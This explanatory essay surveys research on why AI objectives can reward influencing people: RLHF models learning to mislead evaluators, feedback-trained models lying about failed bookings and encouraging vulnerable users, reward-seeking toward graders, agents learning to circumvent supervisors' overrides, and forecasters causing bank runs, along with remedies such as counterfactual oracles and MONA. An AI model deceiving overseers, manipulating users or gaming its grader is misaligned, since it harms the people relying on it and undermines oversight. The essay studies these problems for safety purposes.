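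### Several advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who can consult medical models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each model's goals include good treatment for patients, but it also favors its own company's drug. The doctor might do better by asking several models with different goals than by asking only one.

Suppose there are two companies, and each company's model values a prescription at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if the drug comes from that company. The doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs. Whichever she chooses, the average of the two models' values is the benefit plus 0.1, so the average ranks the drugs as she does, even though neither model has her goal.

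The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals, with no negative weights, is within ε of the user's goal, apart from a constant such as the 0.1. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company could do better by changing only its own model. If the condition holds and an aligned model could show the doctor her best choice, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model.

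The proof starts with the equilibrium condition that neither company can gain by switching to the model that would serve the doctor best. When such a model shows the doctor her best choice, she prescribes the same drugs whichever company supplies the model. So the average of the two companies' values can't rise if either switches. That average equals the doctor's own goal plus a constant, so she can't gain from the switch either. She must already be doing as well as she would with an aligned model.

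A similar result holds if the doctor tests all the models and then uses only the best one. The proof then doesn't have to assume that an aligned model can show her the best choice.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether combinations of AIs come closer to a user's goals than single AIs do. They made 100 AI raters by rewording a prompt and compared their ratings with a target set. For moral judgements, where a language model with the original prompt stood in for the user, the best weighted combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single rater. For films, where the target was real people's average ratings, it had 71 to 75 percent less error. A simple average of the raters did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single rater. In small simulations of the game in which the user picks one AI, adding a second AI usually helped her considerably.

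Competition works less well when the advisers are biased in the same direction. If one model's goal is a dose 5 milligrams too high and another's is a dose 10 milligrams too high, every weighted average of their goals is at least 5 milligrams too high. The same problem arises if the best treatment is a generic drug that no company in the market sponsors. With equal weights, the average adds 0.1 to each sponsored drug and nothing to the generic, so the theorem allows the doctor to fall short by up to 0.1.

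The hospital's ratings model would be an example. If every company trains its model on doctors' approval, all the models will favour what doctors already like, no matter how fiercely the companies compete. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which suggests that AIs from different developers share some leanings. Answers to rewordings of a single prompt probably differ more randomly, so their errors are easier to cancel out.

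Collina and colleagues acknowledge they also assume that the companies find an equilibrium of a very complicated game, and that the user makes the best possible use of the models and draws the right conclusions from what she learns. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), considers many users with different goals and compares AIs that adapt to each user's profile with AIs that see only the prompt.

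*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) is more pessimistic. It considers a superintelligent adviser that prefers the human to be wrong. If this is the only adviser, the human ends up with the wrong answer in every equilibrium. The paper concludes only that competition between advisers "may" help. Guessing would be better than always being wrong, so this human, unlike the doctor and the judge, presumably can't ignore the adviser.

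If competition between AIs works, each AI's goals matter less because the others compensate for them. The user still depends on how goals are distributed across the whole group, and an individual user, such as a doctor, has little control over that.

### Good advice that anyone can read

Even an adviser whose goals exactly match its listener's can do harm if other people receive the same advice. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they asked as someone who suspected a coworker of planning this and wanted to be prepared, it listed possible tactics. A person with bad intentions can ask the second question too. The fact that only a human acts on the advice is no protection in that case, because the human intends the harm.

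*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that wording the answer more cleverly can't always solve the problem. The theorem covers games in which whatever an attacker gains, a defender loses. The attacker can work out anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. The AI can't tell the two apart, so both get the same advice. If the advice always lets the defender find her best plan, it also always lets the attacker find his.

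Large games between a defender and an attacker can be hard to solve from scratch, but knowing the defender's best plan makes the attacker's best plan much easier to find. Suppose a hospital has one guard, a pharmacy where a theft would cost 3, and an equipment store where a theft would cost 1. The guard should watch the pharmacy on three nights out of four, chosen at random, because a thief can then expect 0.75 from either target. If the thief learns this plan, he knows that his best plan includes both targets. He only has to find the probability *q* of robbing the pharmacy that gives both of the guard's options the same expected loss. Solving 3*q* = 1 − *q* gives *q* = 1/4. This example is easy to solve without help, but an attacker may not be able to solve a game with thousands of targets.

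The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because a guard who follows the plan loses no more than 0.75 a night on average, whatever the thief knows. The thief's new knowledge is more dangerous to other hospitals, whose guards haven't read the advice. The theorem also covers only advice that helps the defender as much as possible in every game. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which an AI helps only the defender by publishing some facts and withholding others. This raises the defender's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, whereas publishing everything would not change it.

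In another of their examples, an AI adviser that wants only what is best for the defender leaves her much worse off. The AI knows whether she is strong or weak and can prove it publicly, while the attacker knows only that the two are equally likely. Without the AI, the attacker settles for a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. With the AI, the outcome depends on her strength. If she is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and her payoff is 3. If she is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker infers her weakness from the silence and launches a major attack, and her payoff is −10. Her average payoff is therefore −3.5. If the AI could commit to saying nothing in either case, her payoff would stay at 2.

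The conflict in the theorem disappears if the AI can tell defenders from attackers. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers already give only approved users early access to some of their strongest models. They also suggest that an AI could ask follow-up questions that a defender would find easy to answer. A determined attacker may still learn to answer them.

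## How an objective can give a system reasons to influence people

The economists' models start with an adviser that already has a bias. An AI can get a bias from its objective, the score that training pushes it to raise. If the system can score better by changing what a person believes or does, it has an incentive to influence that person, even if its developers never thought about persuasion.

### Following the arrows

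*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to look for incentives to influence people before anyone trains the system. You draw a diagram that includes the system's decision, its score and whatever lies between them, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. One of the paper's examples is a program that recommends posts and scores a point for every click. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, through their effect on the user's opinions. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the program could raise its score with posts that stir up strong emotions.

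In the exact definition, *U* is the program's score and *X* is the user's opinion. *U*′ is the score the program would get if it showed its usual posts but the user had the opinion that some other selection of posts would have produced. The program has an incentive to control *X* if E[*U*′] differs from E[*U*] for every way of achieving its best possible score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the score.

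A path makes an incentive possible but not certain, and the diagram doesn't show how strong any incentive is. Without a path, a system can still influence people, but it can't have an incentive to do so. For example, an accurate forecast of rain makes people carry umbrellas, but if the forecaster's score doesn't depend on umbrellas, nothing selects the forecasts for that effect.

Suppose the hospital's model could have any of three objectives:

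- **Being correct.** The model says whether a tumour is malignant, and its score depends on whether the answer matches a biopsy result that the laboratory has already sealed. The path runs straight from the answer to the score. The doctor reads the answer too, but nothing she does affects the score. (This changes if the score depends on later events, because a prediction can come true when people react to it.)
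- **Being approved of.** The path runs from the plan to the doctor's opinion of it, and from there to her rating.
- **Achieving a result.** The path runs from the plan to the doctor's belief, her prescription, the patient's recovery and finally the score.

The third objective is a problem for the irrelevance claim, whose second premise is that output has effects only if a person acts on it. If the hospital connected a model scored on recovery to an infusion pump, the model could raise its score by changing the dose. When only people act on its output, it can raise its score only by influencing what they do.

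That is no reason to connect the pump, since the doctor can still refuse. The hospital also wants the system to persuade her to prescribe a better drug. But a false statement that leads to the same prescription earns the same score as a true one, and it earns more if the truth wouldn't convince her.

### A cure that costs nothing

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky adapts an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It answers that the patient will die soon whatever happens, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

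If the objective is to eliminate the disease at the lowest cost, this report gets a perfect score. Developers who meant for the patient to live could instead score the patient's health a year later, and the report would then score badly. But Yudkowsky points out that a system that aims at a good outcome might say something false because believing it leads people to that outcome. For example, a patient who fears an operation might agree to it if the oracle tripled the stated risk of refusing. Some patients would be grateful afterwards, but nobody could rely on the oracle's figures.

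Scoring reports on accuracy doesn't necessarily help. In Yudkowsky's example of how that objective can go wrong, the report predicts that the patient will die soon, and the patient does. Accuracy is a safer objective if the score depends on facts that the patient's reaction can't change. If the disease was treatable, the report would score badly against records of earlier patients with the same test results.

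An objective based on the patient's approval would select against this report and favour false comfort, because few people would give a high rating to the news that they are going to die. If the treatment that works costs £5,000 and the patient hopes for something cheaper, a report that recommends herbal tea might get the best rating that day. Yudkowsky adds that scoring the patient's happiness would create pressure to persuade people to take drugs.

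### When the doctor overrules the model

A doctor who overrules bad advice may also change what the system learns. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. The standard theory assumes that the system's chosen action is the one carried out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes what common learning algorithms do in the long run if a supervisor sometimes changes the action. Some algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower their score.

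Suppose a model's score rises with the dose up to 60 milligrams, but a doctor replaces any recommendation above 50 with 30. An algorithm that ignores her changes will keep recommending 60, while one that adapts to them will learn to recommend 50, the highest dose she accepts.

Adapting can be useful, because the doctor probably has a reason for her limit. But the same kind of learning could teach a model to describe a risky drug in words that don't alarm her. Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can choose an algorithm that prevents a system from learning to get around interruptions. Two models with the same objective and supervisor could therefore treat her refusals quite differently if they were trained with different algorithms.

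### Training on approval

Two experiments from 2024 tested what happens when training rewards approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Automatic stand-ins for human judgement scored the results. A second model trained on people's ratings or preferences scored the question task, and two simple tests of the kind people write to check code scored the programs.

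Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for judging correctly. Training the model raised their approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points and of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on which rating model supplied the score. Correctness barely improved. People accepted 29.6 percent of the wrong programs before training and 47.9 percent after it. Their acceptance of wrong answers about the passages rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one rating model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other.

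The people checking the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Those programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the checkers wrote themselves. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. These models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is good evidence that the objective caused the problem.

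The share of wrong programs that people caught fell from about 70 to about 52 percent, even though they were just as careful. This supports the suspicion in the first section that reviewers catch fewer errors when training has selected for output that looks good. A hospital that measures its doctors' catch rate with one model therefore can't assume the rate will hold for the next.

Someone who read the causal diagram literally would have missed this problem, because no person stood between the models' output and their training score. The models learned to mislead people because the automatic stand-ins for human raters had some of the same blind spots. Anyone who draws such a diagram should therefore treat a rating model as if it were the people it imitates.

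In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training a model on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Only the user could act, and users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and users became much more likely to go ahead. In another setting, a booking failed but the user couldn't see that it had. The model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

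Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because not everyone enjoys a harmful activity or rewards encouragement. They therefore ran a version of a therapy setting in which only 2 percent of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

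An invented example shows why training would favour this. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of ordinary users and 40 percent of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of vulnerable ones. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, giving everyone honest advice earns 79.2 percent approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 11.6 percent. Giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users, and honest advice to the rest, earns 80.2 percent. This last strategy scores highest by one percentage point, so a developer watching the average would see only a slight improvement.

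Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the harmful behaviour. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as before training. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. When another AI filtered harmful conversations out of the booking data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. The users were simulated, so these results don't show how often real people would fall for such tactics, but they do show that a model can learn to identify a small group of exploitable users.

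Developers can now measure and reduce open flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design further training against ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, including on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and in larger models. They also worked better than methods designed by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But a model that flatters only a few recognisable users could still pass the tests if they don't include anyone like those users.

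### Siding with the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader, human or automated, will reward, and produce that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs to test whether they were seeking reward. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. If each copy does what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

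They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Learning that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one.

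This grader was an automatic program, so the model could score well without changing anyone's mind. But if a doctor's ratings determined the reward, the same tendency would favour telling her what she wants to hear.

The evidence comes mainly from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one attempt made during a course doesn't refute the o3 result.

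Researchers have started to study which kinds of training make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

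A simple calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model gets 20 rounds of training, and each round doubles the weight of any habit that earned a reward in it. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts with a thousand times the weight of reward-seeking, which works on all of them. If there is only one kind of task, both habits double 20 times and the trick still has a thousand times the weight. With two kinds of task and ten rounds on each, reward-seeking doubles ten more times than a trick does, a factor of 1,024, so the two end up about equal. With ten kinds of task and two rounds on each, a trick doubles only twice, and reward-seeking ends up with about 260 times its weight.

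Companies want varied training because it makes models useful for more things. If the hypothesis is right, it may also make models more reward-seeking unless companies do something to prevent it.

### Whether almost any goal makes influence useful

There is a broader argument that influence over people is useful for almost any goal. It relies on instrumental convergence, the observation that very different goals can lead to very similar strategies (explained in a reference article of the same name). For example, someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to win an election both need money and allies.

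In September, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks even a benevolent AI much smarter than people would often take control away from them, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

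The argument that an objective gives a system reasons to influence people is most plausible for an oracle with a goal in the outside world, because it can only achieve that goal through people. The argument doesn't apply to a system whose only goal is to match a sealed biopsy result, because influencing people wouldn't change the result. Useful influence also doesn't have to be deceptive. If the doctor and the model share the goal of the patient's recovery, the model can usually do best by telling the doctor the truth.

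*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025) rejects the common claim that a rational agent will tend to protect its current goals from change. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own, because it no longer has that goal. Suppose an AI stops caring about carbon dioxide on Tuesday. It did nothing irrational on Monday, when it still cared, and on Wednesday it has no such goal to neglect. If this is right, it weakens one reason to expect AIs to resist retraining. But the AI would still have a reason to influence people on Monday, because their help could advance the goal it has that day.

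Archer and Suhendra's October 2026 essay, which describes language models as plot extenders, suggests a more basic objection. If a model only continues a story, it has no goal of its own from which to derive subgoals. This is a reasonable objection to treating today's models as master planners, but training can select for influence without any planning. The small model in Williams and colleagues' experiment came across its tactics through random variation, and training strengthened the ones that users liked.

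### Cutting the path

If the danger is that a system can score higher by influencing a person, developers can try to remove that incentive from the objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring their recommendation program on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict what the user would have clicked on before seeing any of the program's posts. Changing the user's opinions would then not raise the program's score.

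A hospital could similarly score treatment plans with a model that predicts recovery from past records, so that neither the doctor's opinion nor her prescription affects the score. But past records contain little about new drugs, and training will steer the system toward plans that the predictor wrongly rates highly. Scoring against the right answer avoids this, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison, but reliable answers are expensive to get, and for many medical decisions nobody has them.

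*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a remedy for use in tasks with several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, earlier steps get credit for later results. Suppose a model summarises a patient's case and then recommends a drug, and its score is the doctor's rating of the recommendation. If the summary leaves out the patient's weak kidneys, the drug looks better and the rating goes up, so training makes the model more likely to leave out such information.

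With MONA, a reviewer scores the summary on its own, considering what it will be needed for, and the summary gets no other score. The doctor's later rating has no effect on how the model learns to write summaries, so training no longer rewards it for using them to make the doctor more receptive to its own recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a programming task, a loan-application task and simple grid worlds.

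The drawback of MONA is that the model learns only those steps whose value the reviewer can recognise in advance. Suppose an odd-looking blood test at the first visit would reveal a rare disease in one patient in 200. A model trained on patients' eventual health could discover this by trial and error. A model trained with MONA would learn to order the test only if the reviewer already thought it was worth doing.

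MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to please whoever approves the current step. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so there was no later step to remove from the score. The model still learned to encourage vulnerable users. MONA could help there only if someone other than the user judged the replies, and judged them better.

Developers can also limit what the model knows about the person who rates it. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them. The model can still learn tricks that work on the average rater, but it can't single out the gullible ones. A hospital that hid the reader's identity from its model would get the same protection, but the model could no longer give a first-year doctor a simpler explanation than it gives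 a consultant.

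## When a prediction changes what it predicts

A system that gains nothing from anyone's approval may still gain from influencing people. Suppose its only goal is to forecast events accurately. People can read a forecast and act on it before the event, and their actions may decide whether it comes true. The system can then improve its accuracy by issuing forecasts that make events easier to predict.

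### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number. One common rule is squared error. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. When the event's true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and it falls to zero when the forecaster reports *q*. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if honest forecasts get the best expected score, as they do here. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1 percent chance.

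A weather forecaster can't make rain more predictable, so it can lower its penalty only by making its forecast *p* more accurate. But if the forecast affects the event's true probability *q*, the forecaster can also lower its penalty by pushing *q* towards 0 or 1.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Armstrong and O'Rorke, who proposed restricting an oracle to a list of safe answers, also considered companies whose investors read profit forecasts. A high forecast attracts investment, which raises the profit. Suppose a company's actual profit is 0.7 times what it would have been without a forecast, plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the company would have earned £6 million without a forecast, a forecast of £6 million leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = £7.8 million. The only accurate forecast is £10.5 million, the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*.

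That forecast is a self-fulfilling prediction: it comes true because people hear it and react. The company's owners would probably be pleased with it. Only one forecast would come true in this case, so an accurate forecaster has no choice, but in other cases several would, and the forecaster could choose among them.

Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if a well-known AI system forecasts that it is safe. If the system forecasts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 97 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 97 percent would each match the probability that results from making them. The expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 for the second. A system whose only goal is accuracy will therefore choose the forecast that causes the run.

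If a reassured bank failed only 2 percent of the time, the same system would issue the reassuring forecast, because that forecast would have the lower error (0.0196). Whether the system does harm depends on which outcome is easier to predict, not on any hostility toward the bank. Hudson (2024) repeats a version of this worry, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one," in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

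Having only humans act on the forecasts offers little protection here. Each depositor decides freely, and withdrawing is sensible once the others are doing it. An auditor who compares the system's forecasts with later events will find that about 97 of every 100 bank failures it predicted did happen, and will probably trust the system more. To see the problem, the auditor would have to know what would have happened after a different forecast.

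### Whether a forecaster would learn this

A defender of the irrelevance claim can object that developers mostly train forecasters on past events, which no forecast can change. During such training, a system can improve its score only by making more accurate predictions.

Hudson lists four ways the problem could still arise. A system might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour forecasters that influence events. A system trained on history might carry its goal over to live events that it has learned it can affect. Developers might also build powerful systems without the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights.

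Competition is the most worrying of these because it doesn't require a forecaster to have any plan. Suppose one system always reassures the depositors of shaky banks and another always alarms them. After a few hundred banks, the alarming system has the better record, and newspapers that subscribe to the most accurate forecaster will choose it. The case that a forecaster keeps a goal it learned in training is more speculative, but it fits Bengio's account of reinforcement learning in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which a system keeps behaving after training as if rewards were still coming. The evidence that accuracy alone leads to manipulation is still mostly mathematical, with some small simulations.

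### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle answers each question as if nobody were going to read the answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question, such as what a company will earn next year, and the oracle writes its answer to a sealed file.
2. A random draw that the oracle can't influence decides whether people may open the file. In, say, one case in twenty, they may not.
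3. If the file stays sealed, a program waits for the event, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score.
4. If people open the file, the oracle gets no reward, however accurate the answer was.

Its reward is therefore

*R* = *I* × *S*(*p*, *y*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, *p* is the forecast, *y* is what happened, and *I* is 1 if the file stays sealed and 0 if people open it. The oracle can earn something only when its answer has no reader to influence, so no path leads from the answer through a person to the score. If the shaky bank would fail with probability 6 percent in the absence of any forecast, the oracle's best answer is 6 percent.

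Armstrong and O'Rorke compared the counterfactual oracle with an ordinary one in a simulation of 26 companies whose profits depended partly on the forecasts. The counterfactual oracle's error quickly became very small. The ordinary oracle kept searching for self-confirming forecasts, and its error repeatedly rose as the companies' circumstances changed.

The main drawback is that the answers describe a world without the forecast. If investors read that the company will earn £6 million and invest accordingly, it will earn £7.8 million. They can correct for this only if they know how strongly investors react to the forecast.

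The scoring also has to be automatic, because anyone who grades a sealed answer by hand has to read it. Profits, share prices and biopsy results can be scored this way. A treatment plan can't, because nobody can follow a plan they haven't read, so it has no result to score. The design therefore works for predictions but not for the recommendations the hospital wanted. The oracle must also care only about its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it could use the answers people do read to make later questions easier.

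### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Forecasters might not need sealed files if some scoring rule made them honest about their own effects. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether such a rule exists. It defines *f*(*p*) as the probability of an event after people have heard the forecast *p*, and calls a forecast honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

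They found that the forecast with the best expected score is usually not honest, even when only one forecast would be exactly right. Suppose that forecast is 70 percent, and each percentage point added to it raises the real probability by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 80 percent then leads to a real probability of 72.5 percent. It is wrong by 7.5 points, but its expected penalty is 0.205, compared with 0.21 for the honest forecast. The penalty is lower because the outcome has become more predictable, which reduces the penalty by more than the error adds.

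More generally, when forecasts of a yes-or-no event are scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by its influence multiplied by its distance from 50 percent, unless it is at 0 or 100 percent. Forecasts near 50 percent are therefore the least distorted. In this example, the error is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also use a bank as their example. If the system forecasts failure with probability *p*, depositors react so that the actual probability is *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would therefore each match the resulting probability. But a forecast of 100 percent has the lowest expected squared error, 0.054, because the bank then fails with probability 94.6 percent. The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent each have an expected squared error of 0.09. The system thus has a reason both to cause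 a run and to overstate the probability that the bank will fail.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, designers can use a different scoring rule to make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In the paper's example, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. The rule also still gives the forecaster a preference between the 10 and 90 percent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

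Changing how the system learns works better. Developers can adjust each forecast towards the previous round's outcome, while treating that outcome as fixed. In the company example, if conditions stay the same each year, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the forecasts gradually approach 10.5. This process doesn't reward the system for making events predictable, but it doesn't favour good outcomes either. In the bank example, the system's first forecasts determine whether it goes on reassuring depositors or causing runs.

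### Asking about each option separately

Sometimes no forecast can come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19. In a simplified version, officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of a surge is above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents the surge. A forecast above 50 percent therefore prevents the surge, while after a lower forecast the surge happens, so every forecast is wrong.

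The forecaster can avoid this by predicting what will happen under each policy, such as a surge without distancing and no surge with it. That forecast is true whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

A system that wants a good score can still lie about the options. In Hudson's example, drug A helps 50 percent of patients and drug B helps 25 percent. A doctor asks an AI about both and prescribes the one with the better forecast. If the AI is honest, she prescribes A, and its expected penalty is 0.25. If it says that A helps only 20 percent, she prescribes B, and its expected penalty falls to 0.1875.

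The claim that the AI's goals are irrelevant fails in this case. The doctor makes the decision, yet half as many patients recover as would have with an honest forecaster. Nobody discovers the lie about drug A because nobody takes it, and the only forecast the doctor can test, the one for drug B, turns out to be exactly right.

Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. Neither forecaster then gains by steering the doctor towards the more predictable drug, because doing so improves both forecasters' accuracy equally. Suppose both claim that drug A helps 20 percent of patients, and the doctor goes by the more optimistic forecast for each drug. If one forecaster switches to the true figure, the doctor prescribes A. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster gets the better score.

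Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive rules of this kind can guarantee that the user finds the best option, so honest predictions about the options are unlikely to arise by accident. In a simulation with eight possible actions, models trained without the remedy predicted the outcome of the chosen action more accurately but were less accurate across all eight, and their users did worse. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

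Other remedies change what the score measures. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. Boeken and colleagues suggest penalising only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, which leaves out the event's unpredictability. For example, suppose two similar banks receive the same forecast *p* and then fail or survive independently, each with probability *q* of failing. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are 1 for failure and 0 for survival, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) averages (*p* − *q*)². A forecaster with this penalty expects to lose nothing by forecasting either 5 or 97 percent, since either forecast would make itself accurate. It therefore has no reason to cause a run, but also no reason to prevent one. The method also needs repeated cases,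 which a national election doesn't provide because each is held only once.

### Scientist AI

All these scoring rules assume a system that wants a good score. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, hopes to build a predictor without that goal. The proposal, "Scientist AI", first appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It combines a model of how the world works with a system that uses it to answer questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act. They want to limit the last two, whereas letting only humans act on an AI's output limits only its ways to act.

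Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on a "disinterested" predictor sets out the current design. Before training, software labels most text as something somebody said, while measurements and proofs count as facts. For example, a sentence from a drug company's brochure becomes "the company wrote in 2025 that drug A is safe". To explain why the company wrote that, the predictor has to estimate whether drug A is safe. This is supposed to keep it from repeating the company's claim or adopting the company's aims.

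Training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed collection of data. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance, meaning that nothing in training may favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. If people later observe the effects of its forecasts, they can add those effects to a future predictor's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

The predictor can still account for the effect of its own forecasts. If the question is what the company will earn if someone publishes a forecast of £6 million, the predictor should output £7.8 million. Separate software then searches for a forecast that would still be true after publication. In the bank example it would find both 5 and 97 percent, and it would choose between them by rules that people wrote and can inspect. If no forecast would come true, as in the Covid example, the software can publish the one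 with the smallest error. It can also withhold a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would be too dangerous.

This improves on the accuracy-seeker. Somebody still has to decide that a saved bank is better than a failed one, but that choice is written into a rule that others can read and argue about.

### How safe such a predictor would be

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

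P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

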